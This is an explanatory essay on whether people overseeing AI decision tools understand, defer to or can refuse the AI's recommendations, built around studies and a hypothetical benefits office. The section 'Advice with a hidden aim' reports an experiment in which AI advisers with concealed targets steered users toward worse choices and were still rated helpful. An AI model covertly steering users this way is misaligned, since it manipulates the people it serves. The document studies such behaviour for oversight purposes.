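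Hase and Bansal looked for the same problem in explanations of AI systems. Trained undergraduates made 2,166 predictions of how models would classify film reviews and people's incomes, with and without five kinds of explanation. They also rated how well each explanation showed the reasons for the model's output. The study found no evidence that higher ratings went with better predictions. On the income data, an explanation that combined several methods was rated 5.1 out of 7 on average but improved accuracy by 0.3 percentage points. Only one method, which lists the features that pushed a prediction up or down, clearly helped on that data, raising accuracy by about 11 percentage points from a baseline of 71 percent. The samples were small, so the other methods may have had weaker benefits that the study did not detect.

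Studies still commonly ask people to rate their own understanding. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) tested AI-written text that explains technical charts of a model's behaviour. The text raised perceived understanding by 0.35 points on a five-point scale and perceived trust by 0.26, and the extra trust appeared to come from people feeling that they understood. If they didn't actually understand, that trust is misplaced, and ratings alone can't reveal this.

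### What explanations change

An influential early test, *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018), suggested that explanations from an AI system, the obvious remedy for poor understanding, could backfire. The paper reports four experiments with 3,800 people. In the first, 1,250 people estimated the prices of New York apartments, most of them with help from a statistical model. Everyone who had the model saw the same apartments and the same predictions, but the model used either two features or eight, and people either saw its formula or did not.

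People who saw the two-feature formula were the best at guessing what the model would predict, but they followed its predictions no more closely than others did, even though doing so would have made their own estimates more accurate. Two of the twelve apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model predicted prices for them that were far too high. People who had seen a formula were less likely to correct those mistakes. The researchers suspected information overload, and when they added a note pointing out the unusual apartments, the difference essentially disappeared. So a display can help people predict a model's output while making them worse at noticing when that output is wrong.

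Explanations from today's language models are fluent prose, which is easier to read than a formula and possibly more misleading. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked 28 people to predict GPT-4's yes-or-no answers to altered questions. When people saw GPT-4's own explanations, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, while their accuracy rose from 61.4 to 63.4 percent, or about 14 more correct predictions in 700. The explanations helped most when they stated a criterion that people could apply to the altered question. Some explanations led people to abandon a correct prediction because of a plausible detail that had no bearing on GPT-4's answer.

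Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, studied people who could not check the answer for themselves. They gave high-school graduates eight hard problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, each with an AI system's answer. Half of the answers were wrong, and participants earned a bonus for each answer they correctly judged as right or wrong. Each of the five groups had 25 people. The third column below follows from the other figures they published.

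| What people saw | Right answers they accepted | Wrong answers they accepted | All judgements that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer alone | 61% | 53% | 54% |
| A summary of the model's reasoning | 65% | 52% | 56% |
| The model's full reasoning text | 76% | 55% | 60% |
| An explanation of why the answer is right | 75% | 58% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 68% | 47% | 60% |

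An explanation of why the answer was right made people accept more right answers and more wrong ones. Only arguments on both sides clearly reduced acceptance of wrong answers while increasing acceptance of right ones. Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so even the gap between 58 and 47 percent could be partly luck. The paper also concludes that one-sided explanations increase "false trust", which it defines as the share of accepted answers that are wrong. By that definition, false trust was highest among people who saw no explanation, at 47 percent. One-sided explanations lowered the share because they led people to accept more wrong answers but many more right ones. An office that cares about wrongful denials should count the wrong recommendations its officers accept.

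Explanations raise confidence easily because a language model can justify a wrong answer as fluently as a right one. The justification may not describe how the model reached its answer, and it comes from the same source as the recommendation. In the back-injury claim, an explanation that cites the lack of medical evidence after March sounds careful but repeats the mistake. The officer learns nothing about the specialist's letter, the system's trouble with scans, or what would prove the denial wrong.

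Newer work on "actionable" explanations starts from what the reader will do with them. Mansi, Kim and Riedl (2026), in *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI*, showed nine doctors and five teachers a mock-up of an AI tool and asked how they would use it to choose a drug dose or place a student in a course. From the interviews they compiled 12 categories of information and 60 actions people would take with that information. Some actions happened within the tool, such as requesting more information, and others outside it, such as ringing a pharmacist. Some were only changes in what the person thought. For example, one doctor said that after seeing which variables the model used, they would probably trust it more.

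The catalogue lets designers state in advance what each piece of information is for and then check whether people use it that way. An office might list the documents the AI system has read so that officers notice a missing letter and phone the clinic. If nobody phones, the list has failed, even if officers say it is clear. The doctors and teachers described what they would do on a screen that didn't respond, so it remains to be shown that explanations designed this way lead to better decisions.

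### Finished work that people could not explain

A person's understanding of a decision is harder to maintain when an AI agent does most of the work. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) watched 20 professionals at a large technology company think aloud while they worked on a data-science test that a major US company had used in hiring. Participants had 30 minutes and an AI agent to build a model predicting which employees would leave. The data did not record who had left, which was stated in the instructions, so participants had to construct a reasonable substitute for that information.

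Left to itself, the agent built the stand-in from the same variables it then used to predict that stand-in. This is like defining "likely to leave" as "works long hours" and then finding that long hours predict leaving. The resulting accuracy of 90 percent or more looked impressive but was meaningless. Of the 15 participants who submitted a trained model, 11 submitted one with this flaw, and none of the 11 noticed it.

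The researchers scored each submission for completeness and validity. They also checked whether participants could answer five questions about their own work, such as which variables the model used and whether its reasoning was circular. People who let the agent build the model completed 68 percent of the required work on average, against 27 percent for those who steered it by hand, but their work was less valid (52 percent against 62). Ma and colleagues conclude that people who delegated more were more likely to produce invalid solutions, but the evidence for this is weaker than for completeness. The difference in validity between participants with high and low understanding was not statistically significant. People who steered by hand also finished less of the work, so they had fewer chances to make mistakes.

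The link with understanding was stronger. The more a participant led the work, the better they could answer questions about it (a correlation of 0.73). One designer, who had rated their own way of working as human-led beforehand, sent the agent two messages, completed everything and could not answer any of the questions.

Experts more often left work unfinished so they could inspect what the agent was doing. They averaged 51 percent on the questions, against 22 percent for novices, but their work was about 15 percentage points less complete. One expert data scientist answered every question correctly but completed only an eighth of the work. However, three of the eight experts handed most of the work to the agent, stopped inspecting it, and scored zero. Participants who trusted AI more at the start were more confident in their results, but their results were no better.

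Participants also reviewed a flawed analysis without AI help. Seventy percent caught a mistake, visible in the text, in how the analysis selected people. Nobody noticed that a passage treated a correlation of −0.005 as a real relationship, because noticing it required comparing the words with the number. Benefits officers may similarly miss that a summary contradicts the payslip when the summary reads well.

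Ma and colleagues present these findings as hypotheses for larger studies. Job applicants had several days for the test, and an expert with more time might both finish the work and understand it. But an officer with a long queue of claims faces time pressure closer to that of the person with 30 minutes.

### Learning with an AI assistant

Since the 20 professionals chose how much to delegate, the study cannot show that delegation reduced their understanding. A randomised experiment at Anthropic comes closer to testing this. For *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 software developers who had never used Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two programming tasks and was given instructions and web search. Half also had an assistant based on GPT-4o, which would write the complete solution if asked.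 Afterwards everyone took a 14-question quiz without AI.

In Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026), the developers with the assistant averaged 50 percent on the quiz, and those without it averaged 67 percent. The developers with the assistant finished about two minutes sooner on average, but that difference could be due to chance. The gap in scores was widest on questions about finding errors, the skill that someone supervising an AI system needs most. Developers without the assistant ran into more errors during the tasks (a median of three, against one), and Shen and Tamkin think they learned from fixing them.

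Screen recordings showed six ways of using the assistant.

| How developers used the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions until they understood it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
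| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

Developers who used the assistant to understand the code scored about as well as those who had no assistant, while those who used it to avoid understanding scored far worse. The two highest scorers began much like the four who handed over everything, and differed mainly in asking questions afterwards. Retyping the assistant's code instead of pasting it made no noticeable difference. But the groups were tiny and people chose their own approach, so more curious programmers may have both asked more questions and learned more. Only the overall gap, 50 percent with the assistant and 67 percent without, comes from comparing randomly assigned groups.

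Self-reports were more accurate here than elsewhere. Developers without the assistant correctly reported learning more than those with it. A survey may therefore detect a difference between two groups even when it does not reliably show what any one officer understands.

Other experiments found similar results. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solving logic puzzles asked for AI help more often when it was easy to get, and those who asked did worse once it was removed. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports that controlled experiments repeatedly find better immediate performance with AI but flat or lower unaided performance afterward, and that the results depend heavily on how people interact with the system. It also cautions that this does not prove AI is eroding learning at scale, because the data companies collect on AI use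 measure what people produce, not what they learn.

Shen and Tamkin gave their quiz minutes after the tasks, so the gap might shrink or grow over months of work. They did not test AI agents, but expect them to have a larger effect than the chat assistant they studied. For a benefits office, the findings matter most for new staff and new rules. An officer who learns a revised rule on back injuries by approving recommendations may never acquire the knowledge needed to judge them, which is different from losing a skill. The office would have to test officers without AI to find out. It should supervise the test, because about a third of the people told not to use AI in Shen and Tamkin's early trials used it anyway.

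### How much each role needs to understand

None of the tests above requires a benefits officer to know how a neural network works. An officer can learn that the AI system misses scanned letters without knowing why. It would be odd to require more, since people drive without knowing how a gearbox works.

The comparison with cars doesn't hold for failures, though. A driver usually notices when a car stops working, and someone else has inspected the brakes. But a wrong denial looks just like a right one, and the office has made the officer responsible for checking. How much someone needs to understand therefore depends on which errors they are supposed to catch.

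An officer who decides claims one by one needs to know each case well, recognise the kinds of claim the AI system handles badly, and be able to say what would overturn its recommendation. An officer who has delegated simple claims to the system no longer needs to know each of those cases, but needs a better grasp of the system's limits because no one is reading the files. A manager who decides which claims the system may handle needs its error rates for each type of claim, and the engineers who maintain it need to know how it works inside. A claimant who has been denied needs to know the grounds and what evidence would change the decision in order to appeal effectively. Anyone who approves an AI agent's actions needs to know what each action will do and whether it can be undone, since otherwise they have no basis for refusing.

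An office can turn these needs into pass marks, such as the share of planted gaps that officers must find. If well-trained officers with enough time still miss most of the gaps in certain claims, more explanation on the screen is unlikely to help. The office then needs to add another safeguard for those claims, such as an automatic check that the AI system has received every letter listed in the file, or stop using the system for them.

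## Does the person choose, or does the AI's preference settle the matter?

An officer can understand a claim thoroughly and still follow the AI system's recommendation simply because the system made it. This is easiest to study when the correct decision is known, because researchers can then tell which recommendations the officer should have followed.

### When there is a right answer

Psychologists who study advice usually ask someone for an estimate, show them an adviser's estimate, and ask again. They summarise the result as the weight of advice:

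weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

Suppose a benefits officer has to estimate how many weeks a claimant will be unable to work. The officer first says 40, the AI suggests 60, and the officer settles on 55. The officer moved 15 of the 20 weeks between the first estimate and the advice, so the weight of advice is 0.75. A weight of 0 means the officer ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means they adopted it entirely. The measure becomes erratic when the first estimate is close to the advice. If the officer had started at 59, a final answer of 60 would give a weight of 1 and a final answer of 58 would give −1, although the two answers hardly differ. If the officer had started at 60, the formula would divide by zero.

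A decision to grant or deny has no intermediate options, so the nearest equivalent measure is the share of initial disagreements in which the officer switches to the AI system's answer. Both measures require the officer to commit to an answer before seeing the advice. In many offices the recommendation is already on the screen when the officer opens the claim, so anchoring may have a stronger effect there than in these experiments.

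The weight of advice measures how far people moved, but not whether they should have. If the claimant turns out to need 58 weeks, following the advice cut the officer's error from 18 weeks to 3. If the claimant needs only 38, following the advice raised the error from 2 weeks to 17.

An office usually wants appropriate reliance, which means following the AI system when it is right and not following it when it is wrong. Overreliance is accepting a wrong recommendation, and underreliance is rejecting a right one. An office that already calculates hit rates and false-alarm rates can use them to measure both. The overreliance rate is 100 percent minus the hit rate, and the underreliance rate is the false-alarm rate.

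Underreliance can do more damage than overreliance when the AI system is usually right, though overreliance gets more attention. Suppose the system is wrong on 20 of 1,000 claims, and the officer overrides 15 of the 20 wrong recommendations and 49 of the 980 right ones. The officer's overreliance rate is 25 percent and their underreliance rate is only 5 percent. But they leave 5 errors in place and add 49 new ones, so 54 claims are decided wrongly, compared with 20 if they had accepted every recommendation.

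Skilled people do not always rely on a tool appropriately. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes a study in which 50 professionals read mammograms with and without computer-aided detection. The six most skilled readers became significantly worse at detecting difficult cancers when they used the tool. Six is a small sample, but these are the readers a hospital would most want to rely on to catch the tool's mistakes.

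All these measures concern the outcome. In *How to Measure Cognitive Engagement in Machine-Assisted Decision-Making?*, Fischer and Schraffenberger object that comparing an unaided decision with an aided one reveals little about how the person decided. An officer who rereads the file and changes their mind gets the same score as one who moves towards the AI system's number without thinking. They regard a decision as good when the person can give their own justified reasons for it, and they propose a questionnaire about how people weighed the information and the alternatives. The proposal is at an early stage and assumes that people can tell which reasons are their own.

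### When there is no right answer

Many of an officer's decisions have no ground truth. Suppose anyone who cannot do "suitable work" qualifies for payments, and a roofer with a back injury could manage a desk job an hour's drive away. Experienced officers might split evenly on whether that job is suitable, and no later event would prove either side wrong.

Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin point out in *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (October 2026) that overreliance and underreliance have no meaning in such cases, because there is no wrong recommendation to accept and no right one to reject. They also expect such cases to matter more as AI systems improve at tasks with checkable answers, because judgement calls will become a larger part of what experts do.

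Counting how often the officer agrees with the AI system doesn't help, since they may simply think alike. Herdagdelen and colleagues therefore let chance decide what the AI system prefers. They choose a question with two defensible answers, A and B, and flip a coin for each participant to set which one the system will favour. If participants make up their own minds, the coin should make no difference to their answers. The flip rate measures the difference it does make:

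flip rate = share choosing A when the AI system leans towards A − share choosing A when it leans towards B

Suppose people follow the system's lean 86 percent of the time, whichever option it favours. Then 86 percent choose A when the system leans towards A, and 14 percent choose A when it leans towards B. The flip rate is the difference, 86 − 14, or 72 percentage points. It stays the same if the two groups follow at different rates but the average is still 86 percent. For example, if 96 percent follow a lean towards A and 76 percent follow a lean towards B, the flip rate is 96 − 24, again 72 points. In general, the flip rate is twice the average rate of following, minus 100.

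The flip rate is lower than the rate of following because some people would have chosen the favoured option anyway. Someone set on A will match the coin half the time. If the lean settles 72 percent of decisions and the other 28 percent would have gone the same way regardless, half of that 28 percent will also match the lean, so the rate of following is 72 + 14 = 86 percent. This assumes that nobody picks an option because the AI system opposes it. If a few people do, they offset some of the followers in the flip rate, and the lean settles more than 72 percent of decisions.

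Deferral means letting the AI system's preference settle a question that the person was meant to decide. The flip rate measures how common deferral is in a group, but it cannot show who deferred, because each person sees the AI lean only one way on each question.

### Fifty analysts and a coin flip

Herdagdelen and colleagues recruited 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates what causes what. Each worked with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI agent for programming and data analysis. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) explains that the researchers wanted to check the common assumption that an expert who hands work to an AI agent still makes the decisions that matter.

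Participants played the lead analyst for a fictional farming cooperative that subsidises a voluntary advisory service for its members. They had to use data on the farms to estimate how much the service raised productivity, then recommend either extending it to every farm or ending it. The cooperative's board wanted an improvement of about 3 to 4 percent before it would go ahead, according to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report on the trial. Participants had to make four analytical decisions to reach an answer, and Turner (2026) reproduces the options in *AI advice and expert judgment*.

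| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| What to measure | Yield per unit of operating cost | Crop yield per hectare |
| How to compare farms | Compare their productivity levels, adjusting for other differences | Compare how much productivity changed in each group ("difference-in-differences") |
| Which farms to cover | All members | Enrolled farms only |
| How to weight farms | By production, so large farms count for more | Equally |
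| What to recommend | Discontinue | Roll out |

A separate coin flip for each of the five decisions determined which way the AI agent was instructed to lean, and participants could not see the instructions. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German account of the trial, adds that the instructions told the agent to argue honestly, never falsify data, and change its position if the data clearly pointed the other way.

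On the four analytical decisions, participants went with the lean 86 percent of the time, so the flip rate was 72 points. When participants had already taken a side and the agent then argued for the other, they switched 60 percent of the time. Switching was 53 points less common when the agent agreed with them. IT之家 reports that research experience, education, self-rated expertise and trust in AI did not reliably reduce the effect, although a group of 50 is too small to rule out a modest benefit from any of them.

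The lean had a weaker effect on the recommendation itself. It moved participants' choice between rolling out and discontinuing by 17 points, with a p-value of 0.069. A lean with no effect would still produce a gap at least that large about 7 percent of the time, and researchers conventionally want that figure below 5 percent. The lean also made people 23 points more likely to recommend a policy that did not fit their own estimate, with a p-value of 0.110. With so few participants, these results neither establish an effect nor rule one out.

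The participants did not necessarily keep control of the recommendation, because the earlier decisions shape the estimate, which largely determines what it makes sense to recommend. For instance, if one set of choices leads to an estimate that the service raises productivity by 6 percent and another leads to an estimate of 1 percent, the board's threshold then determines the recommendation in each case. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, Herdagdelen and colleagues predicted each recommendation from the four analytical leans alone and were right 82 percent of the time. Always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61 percent of the time. An officer might likewise argue with the AI system about the final "deny" after accepting its view of which jobs count as suitable.

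### What the analysts said afterwards

Participants remembered most of their decisions accurately, and 52 percent rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. KIberblick reports that nobody suspected the trial had assigned the agent its opinions, and that people who followed all of the agent's leanings were as confident in their recommendation as everyone else.

When participants had to justify their choices, 77 percent repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15 percent mentioned the agent in any answer. Turner takes this as a sign that asking people how much they relied on AI does not fully measure its influence.

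The 15 percent is less damning than it sounds, because people justifying a statistical method normally explain why it suits the data, not who suggested it. Their silence doesn't mean they would have denied the agent's influence if asked directly. There may also be only a few good arguments for measuring yield per hectare, so an analyst working alone might have given the same ones, although that is a weaker explanation for the near-verbatim answers.

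In an older experiment recounted in The Transmitter, researchers gave real estate agents and undergraduates property listings with manipulated prices. The agents had seven to nine years of experience on average, but the false prices shifted their valuations as much as the students'. The students admitted that the price had influenced them, while the agents mostly denied it and insisted that they had relied on the property's features, the neighbourhood and their own judgement. No AI system was involved, so ordinary anchoring may explain at least part of what happened to the analysts.

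These results are a problem for Fischer and Schraffenberger's questionnaire. A person who can give good reasons for a decision and sincerely considers them their own would score well, even if a coin flip had determined which reasons they heard.

### Persuaded, or going along?

Herdagdelen and colleagues leave open whether the agent persuaded participants or they merely went along with it. The difference matters in practice because an officer persuaded by a good argument can defend the decision later and apply the argument to the next claim, while one who merely went along has let the AI system decide and may be unable to do either.

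Some of the evidence suggests that the agent persuaded people. Participants who had taken a side often abandoned it after hearing the opposing case, and many adopted the agent's arguments. But KIberblick also reports that on 77 percent of the decisions, the agent stated its preference before the participant had taken a position, and the researchers suspect that many participants had no view to change at that point. On 39 percent of the decisions, participants neither took a side nor asked about alternatives. The agent rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose the other option.

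The repeated arguments fit both explanations. A participant who went along with the agent still had to justify the choice afterwards, and the agent's reasons were the easiest to find.

A person can also agree with a decision without agreeing with the reasons for it. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, measured the values of 121 people with a questionnaire and showed them eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to leave a stable job for an art residency. Three AI advisers replied to each dilemma. The first recommended the option that the person's values favoured and gave reasons based on those values. The second recommended the same option for reasons based on a competing value. The third appealed to the person's values but recommended the opposite.

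When people chose which adviser they would ask, they most often picked the one that shared their values but recommended the opposite decision, at 40 percent of selections. Its lead shrank when they imagined using the advisers for new tasks. The share who wanted none of the advisers rose from 12 percent when the adviser would only be consulted to 38 percent when it would act on their behalf. These preferences were hypothetical, and the researchers inferred from the questionnaire which option each person would favour. Still, people seem to want more from advice than confirmation, so a person's agreement with an AI system's decision is poor evidence that they also accept its reasons.

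A follow-up experiment could distinguish participants who were persuaded from those who just went along by withdrawing a fact the agent's argument depended on. For example, if the agent had recommended comparing changes in productivity because the enrolled farms were already more productive before they joined, the researchers could later tell participants that this was untrue. Participants who were persuaded by the argument should reconsider, while those who went along might not notice that anything had changed. At the benefits office, a manager could tell an officer who had accepted the AI system's argument about a short commute that the desk job is two hours away, and see whether the officer still thinks the job is suitable.

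### Does it matter if both options are defensible?

The researchers chose questions with two defensible answers, so nobody who followed the AI's preference made a mistake. Analysts regularly take a colleague's suggestion on such questions, which saves time.

Using AI may also have improved the analyses. IT之家 reports that 55 percent of analyses done without AI had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6 percent of those done with it, and that the median time fell from 90 minutes to 65. This comparison is weaker evidence than the flip rate. All 50 participants in the trial had the agent, and the trial randomized only which way it leaned. Nothing indicates that people were randomly assigned to work without AI, so the two groups may have differed in skill or motivation. The gap in flaws is large enough that a benefit seems likely, but its size is uncertain.

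An AI system can therefore improve the parts of the work that have right answers while taking over choices that have none and often involve values. Weighting farms by production gives large farms more influence over the result, and the cooperative's members might reasonably want a say in that. A reviewer who looks only for errors would find nothing to correct. Turner observes that an analysis can have flawless code and calculations and still depend on choices its author barely considered.

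The AI system's preferences are also much the same for everyone. When the researchers ran the agent without assigned leans, it chose the same five options in 91 percent of runs. Analysts working alone would probably disagree about some of those decisions, and their disagreement would show readers that the answer depends on judgement. If they all use the same agent, they may agree only because of that, and IT之家 reports that the researchers worry about false consensus. The same applies to a benefits office where a second officer reviews the first one's decisions with the same AI system. Their two signatures would look like independent judgements, even though the same AI may have influenced both.

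Several features of the trial limit how far its results generalise. The agent had instructions to argue for one side, unlike an ordinary agent, although the 91 percent suggests that an ordinary agent has firm preferences too. The trial used only one task, with synthetic data and no real farmers. Participants knew the statistics but not the subject, and nearly a third had at most two years' experience of analysis. A benefits officer who has spent ten years on back injuries would bring more opinions to the work. The researchers also registered their analysis plan only after 17 participants had begun, which weakens the safeguard against choosing an analysis once the results are known. Such choices probably explain little of a 72-point effect, but they could matter for the borderline results on the recommendation.

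### Advice with a hidden aim

The agent in that trial was honest, and neither option was bad for the cooperative. In September 2026, Sahand Sabour, June Liu and 14 colleagues published an experiment in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) in which the AI adviser tried to steer people toward bad choices. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes the experiment in detail.

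The 233 participants faced everyday financial or emotional decisions, such as choosing a fitness tracker or dealing with a fight with a close friend. Each decision had four options. The researchers designed one to be the best under the circumstances and three to be worse, for instance a product that locks the buyer into a subscription. Participants rated the options, talked with an AI adviser for at least ten turns, and rated them again. One version of the adviser was neutral. A second had a hidden target among the worse options and was told it would earn 100 points if the user ended up preferring that target, 50 for another bad option and nothing for the best one. A third had the same aim and was also given a set of established influence tactics.

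The two misaligned advisers multiplied the odds that people would prefer a worse option by roughly five to eight. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so multiplying them by five would raise a preference held by 20 percent of people to about 56 percent. The largest shifts were 38 percentage points in the financial scenarios and 20 in the emotional ones. Adding the influence tactics did not reliably increase the effect.

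| Share of participants who called the adviser helpful | Financial scenarios | Emotional scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral adviser | 97.5% | 87.2% |
| The two misaligned advisers | 86.8% and 78.9% | 86.5% and 75.6% |

In the emotional scenarios, one of the misaligned advisers scored within a percentage point of the neutral one. Some participants noticed the steering and mentioned possible ulterior motives without being asked.

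The scenarios were hypothetical, and people may be more careful with their own money. The advisers also had each participant's personality profile, which a benefits system would not normally have for its officers. But the office's own targets could give even a non-malicious adviser an aim that its user can't see.

Sabour and colleagues designed their experiment so that one option was best, which let them show that advice made people's preferences worse. A flip rate alone cannot show this. Herdagdelen and colleagues showed that an agent can have a strong effect without a harmful aim, or even a considered one, since a coin toss decided their agent's opinions.

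### Who decides in everyday use?

A much larger study of the same AI agent seems to contradict the trial. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by some 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. An AI model read each transcript, listed the meaningful decisions and credited each one to the user or to Claude. It also classified each decision as planning (such as what to do, which approach to take and what counts as finished) or execution (such as which files to change and what code to write). On average, users made about 70 percent of planning decisions and 20 percent of execution decisions.

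Choosing a statistical method means deciding which approach to take, so it counts as planning. If people make most planning decisions, it seems odd that a coin flip could settle so many of them in the trial.

Part of the explanation may be that the studies measure different things. If the agent says yield per hectare is the better measure and the analyst replies "agreed, use that", someone reading the transcript could credit the decision to either of them. The transcript doesn't show whether the analyst would have agreed as readily to the opposite recommendation. Herdagdelen and colleagues could test this because they randomised which option the agent favoured.

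The situations also differ. People who open Claude Code usually bring their own project and already know what they want built. The trial's participants were given somebody else's problem with a fixed goal, which left them only the choices they were least likely to feel strongly about. People could well make most decisions about goals but defer to the AI on most decisions about method, in which case both results would be right.

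Researchers could test this by running the same transcript-reading model on the trial's sessions. If the model credits the participants with most of the choices that the coin flips settled, the 70 percent figure overstates how much people decide. If it credits the agent with them, the more likely explanation is that people keep more of the planning in their own projects.

The Claude Code data and the trial also seem to disagree about expertise, but the first measured success and the second measured independence. In the Claude Code data, sessions in which the user appeared to be a novice ended in verified success 15 percent of the time, against 28 to 33 percent for users rated intermediate or above. Experts also got more work out of each prompt, with about 12 agent actions compared with five for novices. In the trial, experience did not reliably protect people against the lean. Expertise helps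 people notice that something has gone wrong, which is why the experts in the hiring-test study by Ma and colleagues more often slowed down to inspect the agent's work. But there is no error for an expert to notice when both options are defensible.

### Measuring deferral at the benefits office

An office can't use its ordinary logs to measure how much officers defer to its AI system, because the system recommends the same outcome for similar claims every time. The office would have to vary the recommendation deliberately. A panel of experienced officers could pick out claims on which they split evenly, and the office could then show those claims to other officers with a recommendation chosen by coin flip. It should use closed or invented claims so that the coin flip doesn't affect anyone's income.

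Suppose officers make 200 such decisions. They grant 60 of the 100 claims that the system favours granting and 40 of the 100 that it favours denying. The flip rate is 20 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from roughly 6 to 34 if the decisions are independent. That would be enough to show that the system's lean affects decisions, but not to compare one team with another.

The office should include some clear claims, on which the panel agrees, and randomise the lean on those too. An officer who decides by the evidence should have a flip rate near zero on these. If the rate is as high on clear claims as on close ones, the officers are over-relying on the AI system, following it even when the file shows it is wrong. If the rate is high only on close claims, they are letting the system break ties. The office might accept this, provided the officers know they are doing it and the office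 has checked which way the system usually breaks ties. Otherwise it could change the order of steps, for example by asking for the officer's view before showing the recommendation.

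## Can the person refuse what the AI recommends?

Asking officers for their view before they see the recommendation also brings out disagreements that never reach the log. An officer may think a denial is wrong and sign it anyway, as the cowed officer did, so an office has to measure disagreeing and acting on it separately. The override rate mixes the two:

P(override) = P(disagree) × P(override | disagree)

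The first factor is the share of recommendations that officers disagree with. The second, the refusal rate, is the share of those recommendations that they override, and it measures the capacity to refuse. The formula assumes that nobody overrides a recommendation they agree with, except by accident.

Suppose two benefits offices each override 60 of 1,000 recommendations. In the first, officers privately disagreed with 80 recommendations, so they acted on 75 percent of their disagreements. In the second, officers disagreed with 400 and acted on only 15 percent. The override rate in both offices' logs is 6 percent, but officers in the first office signed 20 decisions they thought were wrong, and officers in the second signed 340.

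A high refusal rate shows that officers could act on their own judgment, not that their judgment was right. An office should not aim for 100 percent, because an officer who leans slightly towards granting a claim may sensibly defer to a system with a good record on such claims. Asking officers how sure they are helps distinguish these cases from the much more worrying ones in which an officer signs a denial they feel certain is wrong.

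### Recording a private disagreement

The simplest method is to have the officer read the file and enter "grant" or "deny" before the screen shows the recommendation. But some officers who disagree at first will change their minds for good reasons once they see the system's grounds, so the office should ask for the officer's decision again after showing the recommendation and before the officer signs. If the 400 disagreements in the example were first impressions, and officers dropped 250 of them after seeing the recommendation, 150 would remain and the refusal rate would be 60 out of 150, or 40 percent.

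Recording an opinion can change what people do next. Officers who have recorded "grant" may defend that answer, or they may read the file more carefully because they have to give one. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2022) notes mixed results from experiments that asked for people's decisions first to correct how much they relied on a system. If officers suspect that managers will read their private answers, the timid ones may enter whatever they expect the system to recommend. Only the bolder officers would then record any disagreement, so the measured refusal rate would be too high.

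An office can reduce these problems by having somebody outside management keep the answers and by asking about only a random sample of claims. If officers override more often on the sampled claims than on the rest, the recording is affecting them. But if officers disagree with 80 recommendations in 1,000, sampling a tenth of the claims would yield only about eight disagreements, too few to estimate a refusal rate, so the office would have to keep sampling for longer.

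### What a refusal needs

An officer who disagrees with the AI system's recommendation needs a working way to reject it, the authority to do so, enough time, another option, and no penalty for choosing that option. An office can check each of these conditions without relying on people's reports of how empowered they feel.

| What the officer needs | What the office can observe |
|---|---|
| A control that works | Whether an override actually stops the letter, and how many more clicks it takes than accepting |
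| Authority | How many overrides need a supervisor's approval, and how often supervisors say no |
| Time | How many extra minutes an override takes, including any written justification, and how many the schedule allows |
| An alternative | Whether the officer can choose a partial award, ask for more evidence or decide the claim without the AI system |
| No penalty | Whether targets, appraisals or meetings count overrides against staff |

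Small delays add up over a caseload. If overriding the AI's recommendation takes 15 minutes longer than accepting it, officers who overrode it all 400 times they disagreed would need an extra 100 hours.

The UK Home Office's Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases tool recommends what immigration staff should consider doing next. According to press reports about its training documents, relayed by the British immigration-law information service EIN, staff who reject a recommendation must write an explanation and tick boxes giving their reasons, while staff who accept one need not explain anything. The ICO's *Decision notice* (2024), a ruling by Britain's information regulator on a request for documents about the tool, reports the Home Office's statement that it sets no targets for accepting or rejecting recommendations and encourages staff to reject unsuitable ones. Accepting a recommendation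 also doesn't carry out the action, because staff must still enter it in another system.

Both accounts can be true. Having no target removes one possible penalty, but rejecting still takes more work than accepting. Written reasons help anyone who later reviews a rejection, and they would help just as much with an acceptance.

### Wrong scores at a child-abuse hotline

A technical fault at the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) a rare chance to study refusal in real cases, which they report in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*. Call workers at the hotline decide whether to "screen in" a report, which means sending it for investigation. In August 2016 the county gave them the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, a statistical model that turns administrative records into a risk score from 1 to 20. The model estimates how likely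 each child is to be the subject of another report and to enter care outside the home, and the worker sees the highest score. If any child scores 18 or more for care outside the home, the worker needs a supervisor's approval to screen the report out.

For a time, some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so the tool displayed incorrect scores. Most of the errors were small. The researchers later calculated the correct scores and compared them with the scores workers had seen and what the workers had done.

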